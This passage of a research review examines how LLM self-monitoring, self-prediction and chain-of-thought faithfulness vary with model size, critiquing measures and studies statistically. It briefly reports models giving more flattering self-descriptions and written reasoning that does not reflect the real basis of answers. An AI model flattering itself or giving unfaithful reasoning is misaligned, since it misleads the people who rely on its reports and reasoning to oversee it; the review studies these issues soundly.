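A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a delta of 30 points. A model that keeps or withdraws all its answers has a delta of zero. Because the model can only keep or withdraw each answer, the delta also determines the AUROC, which is (1 + Δ)/2. A delta of 30 points corresponds to an AUROC of 0.65.

Cacioli's claims about model size rest on one of the six tasks, a set of 90 two-choice questions designed to test self-monitoring. In a typical item, the model judges whether a statement about the speed of light is true.

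| Family | Models, smallest to largest | Withdraw delta (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Next 80B Instruct, 235B, Coder 480B | 30.1, 21.8, 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | nano, mini, full | 17.1, 22.4, 27.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 12B, 27B | 18.3, 18.3, 16.7 |

The delta falls with size in one family, rises in another and stays flat in the third. Cacioli concludes that this rules out a universal monotonic relation between size and this kind of self-monitoring.

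That conclusion depends on how many wrong answers each model gave, because the delta's first term is a share of those answers alone. For some models, the number can be worked out from published totals. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, November 2026) reanalyzed the same responses and counted 87 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 nano on the five tasks with answer keys. The model's accuracy on the other four tasks accounts for 68 of them, which leaves 19 on the 90-question task. The same subtraction gives 8 for Gemini 3 Flash and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave only 6 wrong answers.

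With 19 wrong answers, nano's 17.1 points must mean that it withdrew 7 of the 19 wrong answers and 14 of the 71 right ones, as no other whole numbers fit. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

which here comes to 12 points. The 95% interval for nano's delta therefore runs from about −6 to 41 points, and it easily includes both of the larger GPT-5.4 models. More accurate models have even noisier deltas. With 8 wrong answers, withdrawing one more of them moves the delta by 12.5 points, more than the entire rise from nano to the full model.

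The decline in the Qwen family is larger, at 18.9 points. If each Qwen model made 18 errors, about as many as nano, a 30% withdrawal rate on those errors would have a standard error of about 11 points, and an 11% rate would have one of about 7. The difference between the two rates would then have a standard error of 13 points even if the right answers added no noise, so the decline would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

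The nine deltas in the table average 20.4 points and have a standard deviation of 5.8, about half the standard error of nano's delta. They could all be noisy measurements of the same value. Three such measurements would be in rising or falling order by chance a third of the time. The results give no reason to expect a universal rise with size, but they don't rule one out.

The three Qwen models also differ in more than size. The smallest belongs to a separate line, Qwen3 Next, and the largest is a coding model. When Cacioli averaged the delta over five tasks, the Qwen scores no longer declined steadily with size, but fell from 29.5 points to 23.1 and then rose to 31.2 for the coding model. The GPT-5.4 models still rose, from 5.1 to 23.0 to 27.9, while Gemma fell from 21.0 at 12B to 10.9 at 27B.

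Qwen3 Next 80B also comes in a version that reasons at length before answering. Its average delta over the five tasks is 1.5 points, compared with 29.5 for the ordinary version, because it keeps nearly all of its answers. This gap between two models of the same size is larger than any gap between sizes within the three families.

Unlike d′, the delta also depends on how readily a model withdraws answers. For example, a model that withdrew 50% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones would have a delta of 34 points. A model that withdrew 16% of its wrong answers and 2.3% of its right ones would have a delta of 14 points, but both would have a d′ of about 1.0.

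Even over all 452 questions with answer keys, nano's delta was 10.5 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 21.9, which includes zero. Nano withdrew 48% of its wrong answers, mini 31% and the full model 39%. Cacioli therefore retracted an earlier claim that larger GPT-5.4 models withdraw more of their wrong answers. The reanalysis also found serious grading errors in the sixth task, which used free-text answers, but these don't affect the 90-question task. Each model answered each question only once, and there was no second run of the battery, so it's unknown how much the deltas would vary between runs.

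### The same families with stated confidence

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, tested the same three families with a different kind of self-report. The models answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 each time. These are the AUROCs:

| Family | Models, smallest to largest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
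| Qwen3 | Next 80B Instruct, 235B, Coder 480B | 0.637, 0.621, 0.671 |
| GPT-5.4 | nano, mini, full | 0.582, 0.651, 0.649 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 0.498, 0.528, 0.505, 0.565 |

The Qwen scores no longer decline with size, and the coding model again does best. GPT-5.4 improves from nano to mini and then levels off. The Gemma scores go up and down close to 0.5. They dip at 12B, but the 95% interval for that model runs from 0.473 to 0.534, so its score is consistent with chance. The gains from GPT-5.4 nano to mini and from Gemma 12B to 27B are 0.06 to 0.07 and are probably real.

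Across the 20 models that took both tests, the rank correlation between AUROC on the battery and AUROC on MMLU was 0.00. Noise in the MMLU results can't explain much of this mismatch, because AUROCs from two different samples of MMLU questions correlated at 0.88. The battery results are much noisier, but how the models are asked about their answers also matters. Gemma 3 1B gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the MMLU questions, so its confidence could hardly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. When it had to keep or withdraw its answers on the battery, it withdrew wrong ones somewhat more often than right ones.

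One apparent reversal with size was a software artefact. The first version of the *Atlas* gave GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a much higher AUROC than its larger sibling GPT-oss-120B, which scored only 0.530. Cacioli inferred that the training recipe mattered more than scale. But on 980 of 1,500 questions, the larger model had not stated a confidence that the software could read, so the software had filled in 50. Without those values, the 120B model scores 0.800 and the 20B model 0.793. Cacioli withdrew the inference. The evidence for a reversal is gone, but the 518 remaining answers are not a random sample, so they can't establish that the two models are equally good.

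Scores differ only slightly between commercial product tiers, whose sizes are undisclosed. Among Anthropic's Claude models, Opus is the largest tier and Haiku the smallest. Opus 4.5 scored 0.798, Sonnet 4.5 0.795 and Haiku 4.5 0.767. The previous Opus, version 4.1, scored 0.708. The 0.090 gain from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 is about three times the 0.031 gap between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

### Token probabilities from 1.5B to 72B

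A longer series of model sizes comes from research on groups of models that discuss a question. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, had a model answer a multiple-choice question, told it that other models disagreed, and let it answer again. Some changes correct an error, and others abandon a right answer. Blocking only the harmful changes requires knowing whether the first answer was right, so a filter is limited by how well the available signals, such as the model's confidence, separate the model's right first answers from its wrong ones.

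Hu measured this separation in Qwen2.5 models on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, using 200 questions per test. The scores come from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, not from written self-reports.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1.5B | near 0.5 |
| 7B | 0.78 |
| 14B | 0.73 to 0.77 |
| 32B | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| 72B | 0.81 on ARC, 0.67 on TruthfulQA |

Taken at face value, the results show that discrimination emerges somewhere between 1.5B and 7B parameters and then stops improving, which Hu describes as a plateau.

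If a model got half of 200 questions right, an AUROC of 0.78 would have a standard error of about 0.03. The dip at 14B would then be too small to distinguish from noise, while the first jump would be about nine standard errors. But the precision of an AUROC depends heavily on whichever group is smaller, the right answers or the wrong ones, and large models rarely get ARC questions wrong. The 72B model made only 9 to 12 errors in 200, which gives a single run a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.08, depending on how the confidences are distributed. Hu ran the 72B model with three random seeds, which should reduce the standard error to about 0.03 to 0.05 if the runs used mostly different questions.

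The first jump is also less certain than it looks. In another comparison, with 120 questions per test, Hu reports AUROCs of 0.72 on ARC and 0.73 on TruthfulQA for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and 0.80 and 0.85 for the 3B model. These scores are inflated because each uses the best of three confidence signals for that model and test, chosen after seeing the results. Even so, 0.72 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Discrimination either improves sharply up to 7B or hardly changes across the full range of sizes, depending on which figure for the 1.5B model is closer to the truth.

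Within each test, scores look flat at best among the larger models. A compressed 4-bit version of the 7B model scored 0.89 on ARC and 0.68 on TruthfulQA, against 0.81 and 0.67 for the 72B model. The kind of question matters more than these differences in size. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, the 7B model scored 0.85 on an easier set and 0.58 on a harder one.

### One ladder, three shapes

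A model can also say whether it knows an answer without seeing its own attempt. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. In a separate conversation, they asked the model whether it knew the answer to the same question, yes or no. The separation prevents the model from simply defending an answer it has just given.

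A hit here is a "Yes" on a question the model answers correctly, and a false alarm is a "Yes" on one it gets wrong. Park and colleagues computed d′ from the hit and false-alarm rates, and an AUROC from the probability the model gave to "Yes" relative to "No". The rates below follow from their published figures.

| Qwen2.5 model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference (points) | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
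| 1.5B | 58% | 50% | 8 | 0.20 | 0.672 |
| 3B | 23% | 15% | 8 | 0.29 | 0.601 |
| 7B | 48% | 24% | 24 | 0.64 | 0.676 |
| 14B | 44% | 15% | 29 | 0.90 | 0.713 |

From 1.5B to 3B, d′ rises, AUROC falls and the difference between the rates stays the same. All three are reasonable measures of discrimination, and they come from the same models and questions. Discrimination would therefore appear to rise smoothly with size in a paper that reported only d′, but to dip in one that reported only AUROC.

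Much of the disagreement comes from the 1.5B model. If the confidences for right and wrong answers followed two normal curves of equal width, its d′ of 0.20 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.56. The measured AUROC is 0.67, almost the same as for the 7B model. The small model's probabilities therefore carry considerable information about whether an answer is right, but most of it is lost in the model's yes-or-no answers. At 7B the two measures agree almost exactly. Much of the rise in d′ between these sizes therefore seems to come from yes-or-no answers that reflect more of the available information, rather than from an improvement in the information itself.

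The 3B model's results are unusual. It answered only 36% of the trivia questions correctly, fewer than the 1.5B model's 43%, and reported knowing the answer to just 18%. In Shen's experiments, however, the same model seemed more confident than the next smaller and next larger models, so its apparent confidence depends on the questions it is given.

The curve also changes with the source of the questions. These are the d′ scores of the three smaller models on other datasets:

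| Dataset | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| NQ Open | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| WebQuestions | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The first three are collections of factual questions. The 7B model does best on all of them, but the 3B model does worst of the three models on two. The 3B model scores highest on ARC-Challenge, which requires some reasoning. Park and colleagues point out that a person can often tell at once whether they know a fact, but may have to start working on a reasoning problem before they can tell whether they can solve it.

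### Models of the same size

Park and colleagues also tested Qwen1.5 14B, an older model with the same number of parameters as Qwen2.5 14B. Its d′ on the trivia questions was 0.21, against 0.90 for the newer model. Parameter count does not explain this gap, which is as large as the whole rise from 1.5B to 14B within Qwen2.5.

As before, the gap looks smaller when measured by AUROC, which was 0.649 for the older model and 0.713 for the newer one. The older model's probabilities were therefore much more informative than its yes-or-no answers suggest. The newer model also answered more of the questions correctly, 69% compared with 47%.

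Greater knowledge can itself improve discrimination scores. Google's Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.565 on MMLU, and the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B had 0.771. Cacioli found that Gemma 4 correctly answered 83% of the 321 questions that Gemma 3 had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. On those it still got wrong, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower on average, a difference that could be chance. Gemma 4 had mostly stopped making these confident errors rather than become less confident when wrong.

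The improvement from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 looks different. Of 80 confident errors by the older model, the newer one corrected only 35%, but it lowered its confidence on the remaining errors by an average of 7.9 points. A larger model could beat a smaller one by correcting errors or by being less confident in them, and the AUROC alone would not distinguish the two.

Training models for self-knowledge can remove most of the differences between sizes. Park and colleagues' method, ESMA, makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the parameters, scores every copy, and moves the model toward the changes that scored best. When a copy claims to know an answer, it earns two points if the answer is right and none if it is wrong. It earns one point whenever it says it doesn't know, whether or not its answer is right, so it gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose and admitting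 ignorance.

| Model | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.21 | 0.88 |

After training, the 3B model is slightly ahead of the 14B, and the older generation has nearly caught up. The small models evidently had the capacity for this kind of report before training. Three commercial models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 0.68 and 0.95 without such training, although they answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly.

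The trained models might have learned only which topics they tend to do well on. To test this, Park and colleagues first taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events, and it could then recall roughly half of them. They then trained its self-knowledge on real trivia alone, and its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This is well below the 0.93 it reached on real trivia, but familiarity with real-world topics can't explain the improvement on invented facts.

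## Predicting one's own behaviour

When a model predicts its own behaviour, the prediction is scored against what the model then does, so knowing more about the world doesn't directly raise the score, though it can in tests of confidence. But few of these studies compare models that differ only in size, and a model's predictions can become more accurate without any gain in self-knowledge.

### The hypothetical question

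The best-known test comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*. They give a model an ordinary prompt, such as a list of countries to continue, and record its answer, say "Togo". In a separate conversation, they ask the model what the second character of its reply would be if it were given the same prompt. The correct prediction is "o". Asking for a property of the answer stops the model from ignoring the hypothetical and just answering the prompt. Other properties include whether a number would be even and whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model must predict without writing out any reasoning.

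Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, drawn from six datasets, and tested it on six others. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5.

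A model trained to predict its own behaviour could improve just by learning its habits from the training examples, which another model could also do. To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted its own with 48.5%. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4%. Each model had an advantage in predicting itself, so the advantage can't be due to one model being more capable. For GPT-3.5, however, it was only 0.8 points.

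Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without teaching it anything about the change. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and they are not a series of similar models at different sizes. Only one is a Llama model, and the three OpenAI models, which include GPT-4, come from different generations and have undisclosed sizes. GPT-3.5's weak result fits the idea that self-prediction improves with capability, but one weak model can't establish a trend.

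### Answering the question and reading off the property

Sceptics object that the fine-tuned model may silently answer the inner question and then give the second character of that answer. This would require only two-step reasoning about countries and spelling, not introspection. One would also expect a model to reproduce its own answers better than another model does.

Binder and colleagues call this process self-simulation and think it is probably what happens. But they define introspection by the source of the information, not by how the model gets it. A fact counts as introspective if the model reports it correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes two conditions that this definition treats as one, privileged access to information and computation about the model's own processing. Self-simulation could meet the first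 condition but not the second.

The objection matters for comparisons across model sizes, whichever definition one prefers. If a model self-simulates, its score depends on how well it can do two steps of reasoning without writing anything down. A larger model could get better at that without gaining any new access to itself. Binder and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of this unwritten reasoning may explain some of the failures they found, such as models struggling to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write.

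### Twenty-one models judge sentences

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself best even without special access to its own workings. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) control for this resemblance in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models, from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning.

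One of their two domains is grammar. For two nearly identical sentences, S₁ and S₂, one of them ungrammatical, a model's direct preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. Song and colleagues also asked the model which sentence was better, and measured its prompted preference from the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". The other domain is word prediction, in which the model compares two possible last words for a passage. The passages came from Wikipedia and recent news, and there were also nonsense sentences and random strings of words, for which no answer is correct.

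Song and colleagues correlated model A's prompted preferences with model B's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. After accounting for how similar the two models' direct preferences were, they found that the correlation was no higher when A and B were the same model. On grammar, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model.

The strictest comparison uses OLMo-2, a family whose developers released several versions of the 7B and 13B models, trained on the same data in different orders. Across all the datasets, the difference between the correlation within a single OLMo-2 model and the correlation between two of them ranged from −0.011 to +0.008, which is consistent with zero. Song and colleagues also found no same-model advantage among models with at least 70 billion parameters.

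The study includes four sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 7B, 32B and 72B) and three of Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B and 405B). But its numerical results on size pool all the families, so they can't show whether the curve within either family is smooth. The pooled regression predicts the correlation from the logarithms of both models' sizes. Putting two of the Qwen2.5 sizes into it gives these values:

| Model that answers | Model whose probabilities it is compared with | Grammar | Wikipedia | Random words |
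|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 72B | 72B | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 72B | 1.5B | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

On both word tasks, the answers of a 72B model fit the probabilities of a 1.5B model at least as well as those of a model its own size, and better than a 1.5B model's answers do. The larger model's answers are more informative about models in general, so the improvement with size in the first two rows, especially on random words, doesn't by itself show that self-knowledge improves. On grammar, large models' answers do fit large models best, but Song and colleagues found that a model's answers had no advantage in fitting its own probabilities there either.

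Song and colleagues suggest that Binder's team found an advantage because they fine-tuned their models and did not control for similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. On this view, the results don't show that a model is aware of its own processing.

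### Games that reward self-knowledge

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models' self-knowledge through their decisions instead of asking them to describe themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that knows which questions it would get wrong should pass those on. Ackerman measured how well each model's decisions matched its earlier right and wrong answers, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3.

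Newer and more capable models generally did better, but habits also affected the results. OpenAI's models tended to answer questions themselves when they should have delegated, which may explain GPT-5's weak score. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member alone, and only on two of the four question sets.

The Second Chance Game is closer to self-prediction. The model sees a question it has answered before, learns that its answer was wrong, and must choose a different one. It does not see the old answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. Because any change of wording leads models to change some answers, Ackerman also used a neutral prompt, which said that the answer had been lost. If c is the share of answers that change, the score is

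(c_game − c_neutral) / (1 − c_neutral).

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50% in the game scores 0.375. Perfect self-prediction would score 1, but the best models scored only about 0.5.

A model could also score above zero by guessing, picking implausible options or answering more randomly. Ackerman checked for these strategies in the models whose token probabilities are available, which allows two comparisons between larger and smaller models of the same generation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, changed its answers on both sets more than the neutral prompt would explain, but its answers also became more random. The smaller Flash-Lite passed every check on the science questions and showed no effect on the factual ones. The larger model did not clearly do better in either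 pair, though pass-or-fail checks could hide a difference in strength.

### Forecasts of success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task, then attempted the task in a separate conversation. All the models overestimated their success, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

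Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by their scores on other benchmarks. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell at every step and AUROC tended to rise. Neither measure showed a trend among the Llama or GPT models. Most Claude models still discriminated worse than several Llama and GPT models, so their improvement started from a low level.

This is some of the most direct evidence on whether larger models are better at predicting their own success, but the models within each of the three families differ in more than size. The Llama group spans several releases, the GPT group mixes generations, and the Claude group mixes generations and product tiers. The Claude trend could therefore come from changes in training rather than size.

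In another experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. Each model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. Its confidence already partly predicted which tasks it could solve, and it earned more by becoming more cautious. Claude Opus 4, from a larger product tier, did worse than every Sonnet model. Profit could thus rise or fall with model size because of differences in caution alone.

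Scale did not clearly help on longer tasks either. Barkan and colleagues had ten models repair software over many steps and update their forecasts as they worked. Overconfidence fell substantially only in GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten.

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, report a more favourable result for scale. They asked models to list everything they knew about a topic and checked whether each recalled too much, too little or the right amount. They concluded that all the models they tested know how much they know, provided they are large enough. The two results don't conflict, because knowing where a list of facts should end is a narrower skill than predicting success on an unfamiliar task.

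### Why accuracy can change without self-knowledge

Suppose a small model chooses the wealth-seeking option on 60% of prompts and a larger one does so on 85%. If each model always predicts that it will choose that option, self-prediction accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, even though neither model can predict which prompts will lead it to choose differently. If the larger model's choices were more evenly split than the smaller one's, the same strategy would make accuracy fall with size.

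Randomness also limits the score. If a model gives its most common answer to a prompt 70% of the time, no predictor can be right more often than that on the prompt. Larger models may be more predictable to themselves. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared how uncertain models are about the next token in their own text and in text by other models. At around 2B parameters, their uncertainty was essentially the same on both. The gap grew with size, and at around 70B uncertainty was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on the models' own text, which is equivalent to choosing among 10% to 33% fewer equally likely tokens at each step.

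Larger models may also know more about how language models behave in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each school subject when a user disagrees. The model predicts these rates, and its score is the correlation between its predictions and the actual rates.

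When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.24 on average. When Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about capable AI agents in general, the answers predicted the models' behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' self-predictions was more accurate, at 0.35. Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general mainly made the answers more flattering.

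They also compared six small-to-mid-size models with three frontier models, each tested with and without reasoning. On the four tests suited to this comparison, the average correlation was 0.32 for the smaller models and 0.36 for the frontier models when both saw the questions. With only a description of the situation, the frontier models scored 0.02 higher (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is possible. Where the frontier models' predictions did improve, they were no more specific to the model making them.

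The choice of score can reverse the apparent trend. Some frontier models almost never misbehaved in tests where they acted as agents. A model like this that predicted zero misbehaviour everywhere would be almost perfectly accurate, but the correlation between its predicted and actual behaviour would be meaningless because there would be almost no variation to predict. Blandfort and Pawar excluded such cases. A comparison across model sizes that included them could show accuracy rising while correlation fell.

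Fine-tuning adds another complication, because it changes the behaviour that the model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's training on four models from different families:

| Model | Accuracy on single answers, before and after | Correlation for general tendencies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8%, 73.6% | 0.18, 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 34.2%, 70.2% | 0.13, 0.20 |
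| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9%, 64.7% | 0.03, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2%, 71.4% | 0.02, 0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting single answers but hardly improved at describing how they tend to behave. Even an apparent improvement in describing tendencies may not reflect self-knowledge. In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama on its own rates of agreement with various statements. The correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour on a test of demographic bias then rose by 0.22. But a prediction based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.13, because the training had made Llama more like the others, so only the remaining 0.09 could reflect self-knowledge.

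### Comparing a model with an outside predictor

Subtracting another model's accuracy from the model's own removes much of this ambiguity, but researchers disagree about whether any advantage remains. Naphade and colleagues found that models predict their own answers better than other models do, without any fine-tuning (p = 0.021). Qwen3 235B had the lowest self-prediction scores in their comparison but still predicted itself better than the others could, which a ranking by raw accuracy would have missed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that Qwen3 models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than other models' explanations were (scores of 34.2% and 31.2%).

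Other comparisons found no advantage. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to judge claims about what would change their answers, and each did as well when trained on claims about the other model as when trained on claims about itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that a stronger Qwen model explained Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed an advantage on one task. Song's null result extends to 405B, which is evidence against attributing these findings to the models' small size.

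In Binder's results, GPT-4o's self-predictions were 12 points more accurate than GPT-3.5's, and an outside predictor can help explain the difference. If the 0.8-point advantage reported for GPT-3.5 is relative to Llama 70B, the outside predictor in the paper's main comparison, then Llama predicted GPT-3.5 with about 36.5% accuracy and GPT-4o with 36.6%. In that case, GPT-4o was no easier to predict from outside, so its higher score must have another source. It may have had better access to its own tendencies, or it may only have been better at working out an answer silently and reading off the second character.

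## Explaining one's own reasoning

Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it gives the real basis of the answer. A model that can work out an answer without writing out the steps doesn't depend on them, which helps explain why faithfulness is known to change unevenly with model size. Nobody can observe the basis of an answer directly, so every test of faithfulness is indirect, and different tests give curves of different shapes.

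### A middle size comes out best

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed the chain of thought and checked whether the model's answer changed. They argued that if the answer stays the same, the written steps did not determine it, and there is no strong reason to think the steps describe how the model reached it. They tested chat models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

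On six of the eight tasks, the 13B model changed its answer most often when it reasoned first, and so scored as the most faithful. Smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, perhaps because they could not yet use it. Lanham and colleagues concluded that models seem to reason faithfully only when they are capable enough at a task, but not too capable. Results on addition problems supported this, since larger models kept the same answer more often, and a model of any given size kept it more often on easier sums.

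For a 175B model they also cut the reasoning short after each sentence. The last column below gives roughly the average chance that a cut changed the answer.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Effect of cutting the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 0.26 |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 0.11 |
| MMLU | 68% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 0.12 |
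| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 0.07 |
| ARC-Challenge | 88% | 0.05 |
| ARC-Easy | 96% | 0.02 |

Reasoning mattered less on tasks where the model could answer more questions without it, though TruthfulQA departed slightly from this pattern. The gain in accuracy from reasoning was a much poorer predictor of how much the reasoning mattered. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting it changed the answer more often than on any other task except AQuA.

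### Why an easy task looks unfaithful

Suppose two models are asked whether 17 × 3 is more than 50, and both write "17 × 3 = 51, so yes". The small model needs that line to get the answer, while the large one can multiply without writing anything down. Without the line, the small model has to guess and may change its answer, but the large model still answers yes. The large model therefore scores as less faithful, even if it did exactly the multiplication it wrote down.

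Suppose four models each answer 100 four-option questions twice, once with reasoning and once without. When a model can't solve a question, it guesses. The smallest model favors A so strongly that its two guesses match 90% of the time. The others guess at random, so their two guesses match 25% of the time.

| Model | Solves silently | Solves only by writing | Can't solve | Same answer with and without reasoning |
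|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| Second | 10 | 50 | 40 | 32.5% |
| Third | 60 | 25 | 15 | 70% |
| Largest | 90 | 5 | 5 | 92.5% |

The second model keeps its answer on the 10 questions it solves silently and on a quarter of the other 90, for a total of 32.5. It looks by far the most faithful, although the example gives no reason to think its explanations are truer than the others'. The curve falls at first because the habit of choosing A disappears, and rises again once the models can solve the questions silently. A harder test would shift that rise to a larger model size, much as test difficulty moves the turning point of ECE.

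For a model that guesses at random, the formula is simple. If it solves a share k of the questions silently, its same-answer rate is

k + (1 − k)/4,

which is also its accuracy without reasoning. In this idealized case, Lanham's measure of faithfulness contains no information about the explanations at all. The exceptions among the eight tasks fit this account. The 13B model was not the most faithful on AQuA and LogiQA, the two tasks on which even the 175B model did worst without reasoning.

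### The replication in other families

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on open models, including three sizes of Llama 2 and six of Pythia DPO, a family of small chat models. To detect habits such as always choosing A, they also ran a version in which the options came in a different order with and without reasoning. These are their results on ARC-Challenge:

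| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Same answer, options in the same order | Same answer, options reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 25.0% | 99.8% | 23.0% |
| Pythia 160M | 25.4% | 99.4% | 22.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 26.0% | 84.0% | 24.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 25.2% | 38.2% | 22.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 22.8% | 32.4% | 25.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 24.6% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.2% | 65.1% | 52.1% |
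| Llama 2 13B | 64.2% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.1% | 76.8% | 75.2% |

The Pythia models were all guessing. The smallest almost always chose the same letter, which made it look extremely unfaithful, but the effect disappeared when that letter stood for a different option. Llama 2 gave the same answer after the options were reordered at a rate within about three points of its accuracy without reasoning, as the formula predicts.

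Bentham and colleagues preferred a different correction. They divided the same-answer rate by the chance that the model picks the same letter after the options are reshuffled, with no reasoning either time. A model that always answers A scores 1/1 = 1. A model that chooses among four options by their content picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so a same-answer rate of 75% gives it a score of about 3. Across models and tasks, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation (R²) in the uncorrected measure and 74% in the corrected one.

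The correction itself creates part of that link, because its divisor shrinks as models start to follow the content. But the version with reordered options has no divisor, and its R² was even higher, at 0.862. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the measure is very informative about faithfulness. If it were taken literally, a model's explanations would become less trustworthy whenever the model got better at the task.

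They also report a V-shaped curve for Pythia that turns at 1B instead of 13B, but the upturn is fragile. Averaged over the eight tasks in their original form, the same-answer rate rose from 24% at 1B to 29% at 1.4B and 30% at 2.8B. When they shuffled the options once and used that order both with and without reasoning, the average fell from 36% to 32% to 29%. Silent problem-solving could hardly have caused a rise in these models, because they were still guessing. In Llama 2, the average did rise with size, from 58% to 60% to 65%.

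Human judgements link faithfulness to accuracy in the opposite direction. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, studied reasoning that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful, and found that 69% of the unfaithful cases had wrong answers. Whether the answer was wrong predicted unfaithful reasoning with an AUROC of 0.696, at least as well as any purpose-built metric they tried. More accurate models would tend to look more faithful by this standard and less faithful by Lanham's.

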